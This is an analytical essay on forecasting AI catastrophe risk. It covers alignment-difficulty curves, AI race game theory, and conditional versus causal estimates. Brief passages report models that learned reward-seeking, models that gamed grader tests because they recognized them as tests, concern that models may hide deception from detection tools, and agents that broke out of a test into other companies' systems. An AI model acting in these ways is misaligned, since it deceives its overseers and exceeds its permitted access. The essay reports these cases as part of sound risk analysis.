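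Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research developed a related framework in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 3, 2026). They want to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, so that developers can change those pressures instead of suppressing the trait. Their framework predicts that, with computing power held fixed, more varied training favors strategies that work across many tasks, including reward-seeking, because working out what the grader rewards helps on almost every task, while a trick for one kind of coding test helps only on that test.

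*Physics of RL* reaches the same conclusion with a simplified mathematical model. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied training must be to make it dominant, but enough variety can make even very rare reward-seeking dominant. This is awkward for developers because varied training is also a natural way to make a model more broadly useful.

A developer can therefore choose its graders, the variety of its tasks and how much safety training to add, but not how strongly each of these affects the model's goals. Højmark and colleagues could only observe that reward-seeking grew during o3's training, and van der Weij and colleagues can only find out how much variety is too much.

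### A curve and a point on it

The same separation works for time, which is easier to put into numbers. A developer that could deploy a powerful system today might work on alignment first. Its chance of success depends on how long it spends, and plotting that chance against time gives a curve. The developer chooses a point on the curve by deciding how much time to spend, but nobody chooses the curve's shape, which people may be very uncertain about.

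In an invented example, the chance of success after t years is

P(success) = 1 − e^(−t/T)

where T is a number of years that measures how hard the problem is. The chance of failure halves at regular intervals of about 0.7 × T. Suppose there is a 60% chance that alignment is easy, with T equal to half a year, and a 40% chance that it is hard, with T equal to ten years. Failure then becomes half as likely every four months if alignment is easy and every seven years if it is hard.

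| Time spent on alignment | Success if easy | Success if hard | Success, averaged over both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 39% | 2% | 25% |
| 1 year | 86% | 10% | 56% |
| 2 years | 98% | 18% | 66% |
| 5 years | almost 100% | 39% | 76% |
| 10 years | almost 100% | 63% | 85% |

Going from three months to one year adds 31 percentage points, and 28 of them come from the case where alignment is easy. After two years, the easy problem is nearly always solved, so more time helps almost only if the problem is hard. Someone who thinks another six months would make most of the difference and someone who wants decades may therefore disagree mainly about T.

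Overall estimates also depend on how much time forecasters expect developers to spend on alignment. Suppose one forecaster is 90% sure that alignment is easy but expects developers to spend only three months on it. She puts the chance of failure at 64%. Another thinks there is an 80% chance that alignment is hard but expects developers to spend ten years on it, and he puts the chance of failure at 29%. His estimate is less than half of hers, even though he thinks alignment is much more likely to be hard.

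Forecasters rarely publish such curves. Greenblatt's risk estimates for his five plans come close, but the plans also differ in how carefully people use the time. In an online debate about whether to shut down AI development or slow it, one advocate of Plan A wrote that the relationship between years of lead time and the chance of success was what mattered, and that a survey was under way to ask respected thinkers how they would estimate it.

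Real curves probably differ from the invented ones at both ends. The formula gives no chance of success when there is no time, but *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* argues that there is a nontrivial chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field of alignment research never grows. Its author, who is married to Anthropic's president, thinks that aligning systems of roughly human ability could plausibly be either trivial or "fiendishly hard".

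The formula also implies that enough time always solves alignment, which would be false in Anthropic's pessimistic scenario. If 10 of the 40 percentage points for "hard" belonged to "impossible", ten years of work would succeed 79% of the time instead of 85%, and no amount of time could raise the chance above 90%. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) calls the belief that doom is inevitable false and "self-fulfilling". It could be if people who thought alignment was impossible stopped working on it. But they could also conclude that nobody should build the system, as Anthropic did for the pessimistic scenario in 2023.

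### How much work fits into a year

A year of alignment research may contain far more work in 2027 than it did in 2023, so calendar time, though convenient, may be a misleading measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to reduce ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Twenty-eight experienced human researchers each had up to eight hours to develop methods for the same tests. The agents' best methods outperformed the researchers' methods and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one the agents had used.

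All ten problems had public benchmarks, so an objective score could show whether a fix worked. Researchers have no such score for some harder tasks, such as getting a model to reveal what it knows, so an automated researcher's mistakes on them could go unnoticed. Automation may therefore help much more if alignment is easy than if it is hard. If it made work on the easy problem ten times faster and had no effect on the hard one, the chance of success with three months of work would rise from 25% to 61%, but the chance with ten years would stay at 85%.

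This matters because developers may have very little calendar time. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous critic CA23 (2026) expects Anthropic to have less than a month's lead to spend on alignment when it reaches the most capable AI it can control. In the invented example, one month gives a success rate of about 10%. How much of its time a developer controls depends on its rivals, but the curves are the same whoever sets the time.

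### What it is worth to know the curve

Although more time can help, a developer has reason not to wait indefinitely, because people may die of diseases that better AI could have cured, and an agreement that holds back less careful developers may collapse. Suppose that each year of waiting is as bad as a drop of 2 percentage points in the chance of success. The developer then does best to stop waiting when another year would raise that chance by exactly 2 points.

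| What the developer knows | Best time to wait | Chance of success | Score after the cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment is easy | 2.3 years | 99% | 94.4 |
| Alignment is hard | 16.1 years | 80% | 47.8 |
| Only that "easy" has a 60% chance | 6.9 years | 80% | 66.1 |

A developer that doesn't know which curve is true should wait about seven years. That is more than four years too long if alignment is easy and nine years too short if it is hard. If the developer could learn the answer first, it would have a 60% chance of scoring 94.4 and a 40% chance of scoring 47.8, for an average of 75.8. Knowing the curve before choosing therefore raises the average score by 9.6 points, a gain that decision theorists call the value of information. Avoiding nearly five years of delay would raise the score by the same amount.

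The calculation assumes that the developer can't tell whether its alignment work has succeeded until it deploys the system. If it could tell sooner, it would learn about the curve by trying. After a year of work without success, the probability that alignment is easy would fall from 60% to 18%, since the developer would probably have solved an easy problem by then.

Real tests are less informative than this, because a hard problem can look easy. Suppose a test always gives the result "easy" when alignment is easy, but also gives it half the time when alignment is hard. The test then adds only 3.7 points to the developer's score, even if the developer knows about the flaw and waits a little longer to allow for it. If the test always gave the result "easy", it would be useless, and a developer that trusted it would deploy after 2.3 years in every case and score 63.0, compared with 66.1 for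 a developer with no test.

Developers have reason to worry about such false reassurance. Højmark and colleagues reproduce examples in which models recognized that a choice between the grader and the users was a test, and sided with the users because they thought graders would reward that. They picked these examples by hand, so they can't show how common the behavior is. In *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, Apollo Research's chief executive, Hobbhahn (2026), described his September testimony to a Senate subcommittee, where he called for action before models learn to hide deception. He thinks the tools for detecting misaligned AI are getting worse as models improve. If he is right, learning about the curve may become harder as the decision gets closer.

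Apollo Research has changed its research partly for this reason. *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) says its first priority is now to understand how trends in training affect behavior. Testing current models comes second because such tests can't show what the next generation will do. Apollo wants to know whether future models will have misaligned preferences by default and whether training against those preferences will fail. Both questions concern the shape of the curve, and the answers would help a developer decide how long to wait, even if it learned no new way to align a model.

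### A different approach has a different curve

So far the example has assumed one technical approach. In 2023 Anthropic thought that if alignment was moderately hard, its best approach might be mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the parts of a neural network do. One recent argument is that this work could be easier than researchers had assumed. According to *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire examined an open language model and found that about 90% of its neurons seemed to have one main function. Researchers had widely believed that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Africa treats the idea that whole networks may be far easier to understand as a working hypothesis for now, and considers its most optimistic version highly speculative.

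If Cammarata is right, the curve for interpretability rises faster than people thought, but the curve for training on human feedback doesn't change. How hard alignment is therefore depends on the approach.

The best approach can also depend on the time available. Suppose that a second approach needs three years of groundwork, during which it has no chance of success, and then progresses with T equal to two years whether or not the first approach turns out to be easy. Its chance of having succeeded is 63% after five years, compared with 76% for the first approach, and 97% after ten years, compared with 85%. The second approach overtakes the first after slightly more than six years. A developer that expects to have two years should ignore the second approach, but if every developer reasons this way, nobody will do the groundwork, even if a longer pause would have made it worthwhile.

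Alignment difficulty can still be a state of nature if the state includes, for every approach, a curve relating time spent to the chance of success. The developer then chooses an approach and an amount of time, and the state determines the chance of success. In practice, nobody can list every curve, because some approaches haven't been thought of yet. Forecasters who put a probability on "alignment is hard" usually have the current approach in mind, often without saying so.

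The table for Congress lists alignment difficulty as having "nearly" the same probability under every bill because a law could change which systems companies build. A law that required developers to show how a model reaches its decisions, for example, would leave every curve unchanged but might move companies from one approach to another. The probability that alignment is hard for the systems they actually build would then depend on whether the law passed. As with the speed of progress, a forecaster can split the factor, giving one set of probabilities for the curves and, for each bill, a separate forecast of the approach and the time that companies would choose.

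## Are race dynamics a choice or a circumstance?

Every part of the race between AI developers is somebody's choice. Executives decide when to start a training run, investors decide whether to pay for it, and governments decide whether to allow it. But none of them can end the race alone, because the others may carry on. The race is therefore hard to classify as either a choice or a state of nature.

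Analysts treat a developer's rivals in three main ways. A *fixed forecast* assigns the rivals' behavior the same probability whatever the developer does. A *response function* describes how the rivals' behavior changes with the developer's own. A *joint decision* treats all the developers as one group that could agree to slow down.

### What a pause is worth

In an invented example, two developers can each continue or pause. The table gives the risk of catastrophe in each case.

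| | Rival continues | Rival pauses |
|---|---|---|
| Developer continues | 20% | 18% |
| Developer pauses | 18% | 9% |

Pausing together helps far more than pausing alone, because one developer that keeps going can cause a catastrophe by itself.

Suppose the rival is certain to continue as long as the developer does. An analyst who assumes that the rival will also continue after a pause finds that pausing cuts the risk from 20% to 18%. But if there is a 30% chance that the rival pauses too, which would bring the risk down to 9%, the risk after a pause is 0.7 × 18% + 0.3 × 9% = 15.3%. Pausing then cuts the risk by 4.7 percentage points instead of 2, so the analyst misses more than half of the benefit.

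The rival might instead see the pause as a chance to take the lead and speed up, raising the risk to 26%. If it has a 40% chance of doing this and otherwise carries on as before, the risk after a pause is 0.6 × 18% + 0.4 × 26% = 21.2%, higher than if the developer had not paused. With only these two possible responses, pausing alone raises the risk whenever the chance of the rival speeding up is above 25%. If the rival has a 30% chance of following, a 40% chance of speeding up and a 30% chance of not reacting, the risk is 18.5%, so the pause lowers the risk slightly.

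A fixed forecast is still correct when a rival doesn't know about a pause, because the rival can't react to it. A company that quietly stops training should therefore expect only the 2 points. To get more, it has to let the rival see the pause and believe it is real, but the rival then also learns that it has a chance to get ahead.

A joint decision would cut the risk to 9%, but only a body that can bind both developers can make one. The developer can only propose it. If the rival has a 40% chance of agreeing and keeping its word, and both continue otherwise, the proposal brings the risk to 15.6%, about the same as a pause that the rival has a 30% chance of following.

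### Can a player put odds on an opponent?

Game theory is the study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Its central idea is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player would do better by changing only their own. Kadane and Larkey (1982), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, proposed doing without the equilibrium concept and treating probabilities in games as a person's degrees of belief. Aumann and Dreze (2005), in *Assessing Strategic Risk*, summarize the proposal this way. As in any other decision, the player puts probabilities on what the others will do, perhaps with help from cognitive psychology, and picks the option with the best expected result.

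John Harsanyi, a founder of modern game theory, replied in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* that this meant "throwing away an important piece of information", namely that the players are rational and expect each other to be rational. He thought equilibrium reasoning could help people form sensible expectations even about opponents who are not fully rational.

The two sides disagree more about where to get probabilities than about whether to use them. Someone who follows Kadane and Larkey can still assign one probability to a rival pausing if the developer pauses and another if it doesn't. But a forecaster who relies on past behavior has few cases of a leading AI company slowing down for safety, so Harsanyi's advice to think about incentives seems hard to avoid when predicting what AI developers will do.

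Aumann and Dreze found a subtler problem. Decision theorists often define a person's probability for an event by the bets the person would accept on it, but a bet on an opponent's move, unlike a bet on rain, can change the game. In their example, two players each get 7 if both choose option B, 1 if both choose option A, and nothing if they choose differently, so both should choose B. Now give each player a side bet that pays 8 if the other chooses A. Each player now gets 9 if both choose A and 7 if both choose B, so choosing A is no longer clearly a mistake.

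AI companies make bets of this kind. A company that buys extra chips in case its rivals speed up loses less if they do, and the rivals can see the purchase. Aumann and Dreze showed that players can still have consistent probabilities for an opponent's moves, as long as they compare only the options they actually have.

### Terrorists as random events

The US government had a more practical version of this argument. In 2006 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) assessed the risk that terrorists would release any of 28 biological agents, such as bacteria and viruses. Experts estimated the probability of each decision the terrorists might make, and a computer combined these estimates with the chances of success and the likely harm. Engineers use the same method, probabilistic risk assessment, for failures in nuclear power stations.

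In 2008, a National Research Council committee reviewing the DHS assessment objected that terrorists watch American defenses and adjust their plans. The committee thought that for decisions this complex, the probability that an adversary takes a given course "should be an output of analysis, not an input". It recommended models in which terrorists pursue their own goals, and advised against using the assessment until DHS had fixed it.

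In a reply to the draft, DHS (2008) argued that its experts had already considered the terrorists' goals and reasoning when they gave their probabilities. It also criticized the committee's alternatives for assuming that terrorists always know which choices will do the most harm. DHS pointed out that even the US government, after years of modelling, can't always predict the effects of an attack. A realistic model would need to include what the terrorists *think* an attack would achieve, and nobody had good data on that.

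Gerald Brown, who had served on the committee, and Louis Anthony Cox continued the argument in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011). They describe an attacker who reads the defender's ranking of five possible attacks by likelihood and carries out the third, so the two ranked most likely have no chance of happening. Another attacker picks the attack that the defender's analysis rates most likely to succeed, so the attack the analysts rank first is the one that happens.

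They also show that relying on a fixed forecast can lead a defender to waste money when the attacker never sees it. Attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if the target were undefended. The defender can cut the deaths from one attack to 100,000, or from either attack to 200,000. B is more likely to succeed, so a simple analysis recommends defending only against B. But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work, and switches to A if it wouldn't. Defending only against B then saves 540,000 lives on average, while defending against both saves 576,000.

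Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, argued that analysts can't take into account what terrorists know when the terrorists know more than they do. They were responding to the defense that analysts already do this. The same problem affects estimates of the AI race, because a company can't see its rivals' unreleased models. Published forecasts can also influence the race, since executives who read that no company will ever slow down have less reason to try it themselves. But assuming the worst makes less sense with a rival company than with a terrorist, because the rival doesn't want a catastrophe.

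A method called adversarial risk analysis combines the two approaches. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020) recommends that an analyst model the opponent's decision from the opponent's side, assigning probabilities to whatever the analyst doesn't know about the opponent's goals, beliefs and reasoning. This gives a probability for each action the opponent might take. The opponent's choice is an output of the analysis, as the committee wanted, but the analyst doesn't have to assume that the opponent is perfectly informed or rational.

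The 30% in the pause example could come from this kind of analysis. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 60% chance that the rival's leaders are worried enough to pause if they are not alone, and a 50% chance that they would believe the developer's pause is real. If both conditions are necessary and independent, the chance that the rival follows is 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%. The developer can also see what might raise that chance. If outside inspectors raised the chance of being believed to 90%, the rival would follow 54% of the time, and the risk after a pause would fall from 15.3% to 13.1%. Banks and colleagues warn that all such methods take a lot of work, and that the probability of the opponent's action is usually the hardest to estimate.

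### *Racing to the Precipice*

In an early model of an AI race, the risk comes entirely from the competitors' choices. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

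A team can therefore make up for weak engineering by skimping on safety. The number μ measures how much engineering capability matters relative to skimping on safety. If μ is 2, going from the worst possible engineering to the best helps a team twice as much as dropping every precaution.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity. A team doesn't care who wins if its enmity is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if its enmity is 1.

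In the simplest case, no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth s × e. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n if there are n teams, and it has now made its own AI more dangerous by ε. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, or s × e/μ = 1/n. Solving for s gives each team's safety level, and the risk of disaster is 1 − s:

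risk = 1 − μ/(e × n)

If μ is larger than e × n, the teams take every precaution and the risk is zero. Armstrong and colleagues derive longer formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ set to 2, the formulas give these risks:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
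| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity both raise the risk in this model, except when it is already zero. Knowledge of the teams' capabilities usually raises it too, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that knows another team is close behind cuts precautions to stay ahead. But knowledge sometimes lowers the risk. If μ is 1, two teams with an enmity of 0.5 face a 56% risk when each knows only its own capability and a 42% risk when each also knows the other's.

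The model also shows why one team can't set the risk alone. With five teams, full enmity and no knowledge, every team chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the risk is 60%. The risk would be zero if all five teams switched to total safety, but if just one did, the risk would fall only to 58%, and that team would win about 3% of the time instead of 20%.

Armstrong and colleagues think people can do little to change μ because it depends mostly on the technology. That makes it close to a state of nature. But governments and the teams themselves could reduce enmity by building trust and reduce the number of teams by merging projects. Each team in the model chooses its safety level only once, so it can't respond to a rival's restraint.

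### Models in which rivals react

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and once the leading firm's capability gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium and they pace themselves. At intermediate levels, both racing and pacing are equilibria.

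The middle case matters most for distinguishing choices from states of nature. The same two firms, with the same technology and profits at stake, may race or pace themselves depending on what each expects the other to do. Someone who knew every technical fact would still have to forecast which they would do.

In the simplest version of the model, the danger is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety. Suppose each firm's profits would grow by 20% a year if both raced and by 10% if both paced. If the danger is above about 10% a year, both firms are then better off pacing together, but racing can still be an equilibrium. The firms in the model care only about profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier if the firms also cared about harm to everyone else.

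*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies competing for a commercial prize, which a company is more likely to win if it arrives earlier. In the model, racing companies would take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to suit the companies as a group, the same progress would take 69 months, and the risk would be about 4%. If only one company slowed to the common pace, its rivals would slow only part of the way, so the world would get much less than the full benefit.

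Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and he set the strength of the competition so that the companies would race at the speed he assumed. If the whole period lasted less than about 13 months, no strength of competition would produce that speed. His estimate of how much a common rule helps is therefore an illustration. The rival's partial response to a pause is more useful, because it falls between ignoring the pause and copying it. Gan adds that under other kinds of prize, rivals might not reinforce a company's restraint.

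Models of races between countries can include the gap between leader and follower. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), two states choose whether to race to superintelligence or pause. The leading state may be able to pause from a position of strength, while the trailing state is tempted to cut corners to catch up. The response to a pause could therefore depend heavily on which state pauses. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes two identical players, so it can't capture this difference. It also acknowledges that the real race may include companies and smaller states.

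These models reach different results about openness because they give it different effects. *Racing to the Precipice* found that knowledge of capabilities usually makes a race more dangerous, because a team that learns about a close rival can only respond by taking more risk. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can watch each other and react to cheating, so hiding capabilities makes pacing harder by letting a firm build a larger lead before its rival notices. In Gan's model, companies slow to the common pace if every one of them publishes its discoveries at once, because none of them can then get ahead. A government that wants companies to reveal their capabilities should therefore ask what the companies could do with the information.

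### The calls to slow down in 2026

OpenAI paused its model training in July 2026 after its agents broke out of a test and into other companies' systems. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, then said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI paused because of a security breach, so the pause is weak evidence of how companies would respond to a rival's restraint.

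On July 28, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories, who included senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary. They wanted to make a joint decision to slow down possible. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, quotes a statement from OpenAI supporting the effort, in which the company says it expects the world will need to pace AI "at some point in the future". The post argues that companies and governments have to lay the groundwork early, or they may be unable to coordinate when they need to. If so, choices made now affect whether a joint decision will be possible later.

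Amodei made his own call for pacing in September, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon supported it. An analyst using fixed forecasts might have given each of the four companies a 30% chance of slowing down, then multiplied these to get less than a 1% chance that all four would. But if the companies mostly follow each other, the chance could be close to 30%. The quick endorsements suggest that their leaders do respond to each other, at least in what they say.

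What AI companies say may not predict what they will do, which depends in large part on the game they are in. Axios called the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. If that game is played only once, a rival would race even if a company paused. In Fudenberg and Koh's middle case, each firm is willing to pace if it expects the other to, so a believable promise could change the outcome. Public support for pacing fits both games, since a company that planned to race would also like its rivals to slow down.

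An agreement from the same month is better evidence. Gan describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) and the chip maker Nvidia signed on September 29. It commits them to safety controls and audits, but it sets no penalties and no limit on how fast they develop AI. Gan expects the audits to lower the risk somewhat without slowing the race, because each company still gains just as much from speed. The companies were therefore able to jointly decide on safety checks within weeks of their leaders' support for pacing, but that decision did not cover pace.

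Fudenberg and Koh report two main objections to pacing. The first is that if one company slows down, a rival will press ahead. This is a forecast about the response function. If it is right, it is a good argument against pausing alone, but a much weaker one against a rule that binds everyone. The second, from critics including the writer Cory Doctorow, is that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of the companies already in the lead. This objection would hold even if every company obeyed the rule, because a group that can agree to slow down can also agree to keep newcomers out.

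Congress could require every developer in the United States to slow down, so for Congress the race among American companies is close to a choice. It can't give orders to a Chinese developer, so it needs a separate forecast of China's behavior for each option the United States has. *AI 2040* provides forecasts of this kind. A single company needs them for all its rivals, at home and abroad. Some companies' safety policies already make their precautions depend on what rivals do.

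## Is the risk given regulation the same as the risk if we regulate?

A government considering strict rules for AI developers might ask forecasters how likely a catastrophe is "given strict regulation". Their answer could be accurate and still lead the government to the wrong decision, because governments are more likely to pass strict rules after an alarming incident. The worlds with strict rules may therefore be more dangerous than the others, even if the rules make each of them safer than it would otherwise be.

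Medical researchers face the same problem. The blogger Dynomight notes in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that people with high vitamin D levels are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels. But people with high levels are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke. Randomized trials suggest that vitamin D itself reduces the risk of death only a little. If we learn that a stranger has high vitamin D, we should expect them to live longer than average, but we should expect much less benefit from taking vitamin D pills.

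The computer scientist Judea Pearl devised a notation for this difference. P(death | high vitamin D) is the probability of death for someone who turns out to have high vitamin D. P(death | do(high vitamin D)) is the probability of death if somebody raises a person's vitamin D, whatever it would otherwise have been. The "do" means that someone set the factor from outside, so its value is no longer evidence about its usual causes. An *intervention estimate* of AI risk is likewise the probability of catastrophe if someone deliberately set a factor.

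### How the safer choice can look more dangerous

In the race-or-pace example, pacing cuts the risk from 5% to 2% if alignment is easy and from 60% to 20% if it is hard. Suppose developers respond to warning signs, so they pace themselves in 10% of the worlds where alignment is easy and in 80% of the worlds where it is hard. Of 10,000 such worlds, alignment would be easy in 6,000 and hard in 4,000.

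| | Easy worlds | Catastrophes in them | Hard worlds | Catastrophes in them | All worlds | All catastrophes | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers pace | 600 | 12 | 3,200 | 640 | 3,800 | 652 | 17.2% |
| Developers race | 5,400 | 270 | 800 | 480 | 6,200 | 750 | 12.1% |

Developers pace in 600 (10%) of the 6,000 easy worlds, and 12 (2%) of those end in catastrophe. The other cells work the same way. Adding across each row gives 652 catastrophes in 3,800 pacing worlds (17.2%) and 750 in 6,200 racing worlds (12.1%).

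Pacing lowers the risk whether or not alignment is hard, yet catastrophe is more common in worlds where developers pace. This is because alignment is hard in 84% of those worlds and in only 13% of the worlds where developers race. The reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox.

A decision to pace doesn't make alignment any harder, so the intervention estimates keep the original 60% and 40% for both options. They therefore match the averages in the original example:

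P(catastrophe | do(pace)) = 9.2%

P(catastrophe | do(race)) = 27%

In the worlds where developers pace, pacing lowers the risk from 51.3% to 17.2%. A legislator who instead compared 17.2% with 12.1% would wrongly conclude that pacing is dangerous.

The error can also make a policy look more effective than it is. Suppose whatever makes alignment easy also makes AI systems easy to inspect, so rivals can trust each other and agree to pace. If developers pace in 80% of worlds where alignment is easy and 10% of worlds where it is hard, the risk is 3.4% where they pace and 46.3% where they race. Pacing then seems to cut the risk by 43 percentage points, but imposing it would cut the risk by only 17.8 points.

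### Forecasts that answer the wrong question

FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* describes a real forecast with a much larger reversal. The forecasting company asked the AI model Claude Opus 5 for the probability that an event caused mainly by AI would do more than $1 billion of damage. The model gave 62% if the United States passed a legislative pause on frontier training before the end of 2026, and 8% if it didn't.

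The question didn't give a reason for the pause, so the model assumed one. It put the chance of a pause at only 1.5% and reasoned that a world with a pause was "overwhelmingly a world reached through a shock". The shock would explain both the pause and the damage. FutureSearch considers this a well-reasoned conditional forecast and says the fault lies in the question.

An invented example shows how little we can learn from the two forecasts about the effect of a pause. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a shock, and Congress passes a pause in 28% of worlds with a shock and 0.1% of worlds without one. With a shock, the risk of a billion-dollar disaster is 66% if there is a pause and 75% if there isn't. Without a shock, the risk is 4% if there is a pause and 5.5% if there isn't. These numbers reproduce the model's 62% risk given a pause, 8% risk given no pause, and 1.5% chance of a pause. Yet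 imposing a pause would *lower* the risk from 9% to 7.1%. Other numbers fit the same forecasts and imply that a pause would raise the risk.

Human forecasters have answered similar questions. For *Conditional Trees*, a Forecasting Research Institute study, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three "superforecasters" (people with an excellent forecasting record) about which events would most change their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The team turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. For a selection of these, eight superforecasters and 11 experts then estimated how likely each event was and how likely extinction would be if it happened. On average, the superforecasters put the risk of extinction at 0.25% and the experts put it at 16.8%.

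The table gives the average factor by which an event would multiply a forecaster's estimate.

| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030, AI systems stop many people from using their money, voting or moving freely | 13.4 | 1.9 |
| By 2050, developers have to shut down an expensive AI system that seeks power | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| By 2070, there is no highly capable AI system that appears to be aligned | 0.8 | 1.5 |

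The condition in the shutdown question should not be read as a policy. Shutting down a power-seeking system is presumably safer than leaving it running, but both groups would be more worried after a shutdown because it would show that such systems exist. The experts would multiply their estimate by about 0.6 if no shutdown had happened by 2050. A government could meet that condition by forbidding shutdowns, but this would presumably not reduce the risk.

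The two groups may also have imagined different worlds when they read the same condition. Superforecasters became slightly less worried when they assumed no aligned system existed by 2070. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that these forecasters may have inferred that highly capable AI didn't exist at all. The experts became more worried, perhaps because they expected such AI to exist anyway.

McCaslin and colleagues did not restrict the study to causal relationships or ask interviewees what causal story they had in mind. This was reasonable because they wanted to find informative warning signs, but it makes the factors unsuitable for estimating the effects of policies. The factors are also unstable because the groups were small. One superforecaster, whose estimate rose from 0.1% to 10%, accounts for nearly all of the 13.4. The others' estimates did not change on average.

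The study also included some popular questions from forecasting platforms, such as whether the United States will limit the computing capacity available to people or companies before 2050. The question doesn't specify why lawmakers would impose a limit, and even a local one would count. McCaslin and colleagues scored each question by how much the answer would be expected to change a forecaster's estimate. Based on the superforecasters' answers, the computing question scored 0.13% of the maximum, compared with 6.34% for the most informative question, about AI systems that kill more than a million people without an effective response.

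A limit can have a large effect even when a question about it scores low. In the race-or-pace example, suppose developers pace in 64% of hard worlds instead of 80%. The risk is then 16.6% whether they pace or race, so learning which they did wouldn't change anyone's estimate. The question would score zero, although imposing pacing would cut the risk by 17.8 points.

Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) let users of the forecasting platform answer ten questions connected with the study. FutureSearch says users of such platforms know that a gap between two conditional forecasts may reflect correlation, but a policymaker who sees only the numbers may not know this.

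Greenblatt's estimates of takeover risk run from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E. Each estimate assumes a level of political will, but that will could have different causes. If a frightening incident produced the will for Plan A, alignment is probably unusually hard in worlds that follow the plan, and imposing it in an average world would leave a risk below 7%. If unusually capable governments produced the will, they would probably handle other dangers well too, and less capable governments that adopted the plan might face a higher risk. The figures are intervention estimates only if Greenblatt held alignment difficulty and the general competence of governments fixed across his plans.

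### Can a market choose the policy?

The most developed argument about this problem concerns decision markets, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 12 cents suggests a 12% chance. A conditional market works the same way, except that traders get their money back if a stated condition isn't met. A government could open one market on the chance of catastrophe if it passes a law and another on the chance if it doesn't, then choose the option with the lower price. Hanson calls government by such markets "futarchy".

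Critics object that these prices are conditional estimates, while a government needs intervention estimates. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (Anders_H, 2015) describes an imaginary presidential election in which putting either candidate in office would carry the same risk, but the market would show different risks. *Conditional prediction markets are evidential, not causal* (philh, 2024) says that such a market can estimate what happens in worlds where a law passes, but not what will happen if we make it pass. Dynomight compared conditional markets to observational medical studies in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, and later gave the example of a market on nuclear war if President Trump orders a no-fly zone over Ukraine. Traders would consider both the danger of the no-fly zone and what the order revealed about his mood and what else he might do.

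Hanson calls the problem decision selection bias, and his 2002 slides, *Conditional Markets*, list it among the possible difficulties. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he argues that conditional and causal estimates differ only when the decision uses information that the prices don't reflect. He proposes letting the market decide directly, or letting the decision-makers trade and so reveal what they know. He also wants them to announce exactly when they will decide, and he thinks serious bias would be rare.

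Dynomight's 2025 reply used an example with two coins. Coin A has a 60% chance of landing heads. Coin B always lands the same way, and there is a 59% chance that it always lands heads. Traders buy contracts that pay $1 for heads, and the market operator flips only the coin with the higher price and refunds bets on the other. Coin A is the better choice, but a trader who expects others to discover the truth about coin B should pay more for B. If B always lands heads, its price will rise, the operator will flip it, and the trader will win. If it always lands tails, its price will fall and the trader will get a refund.

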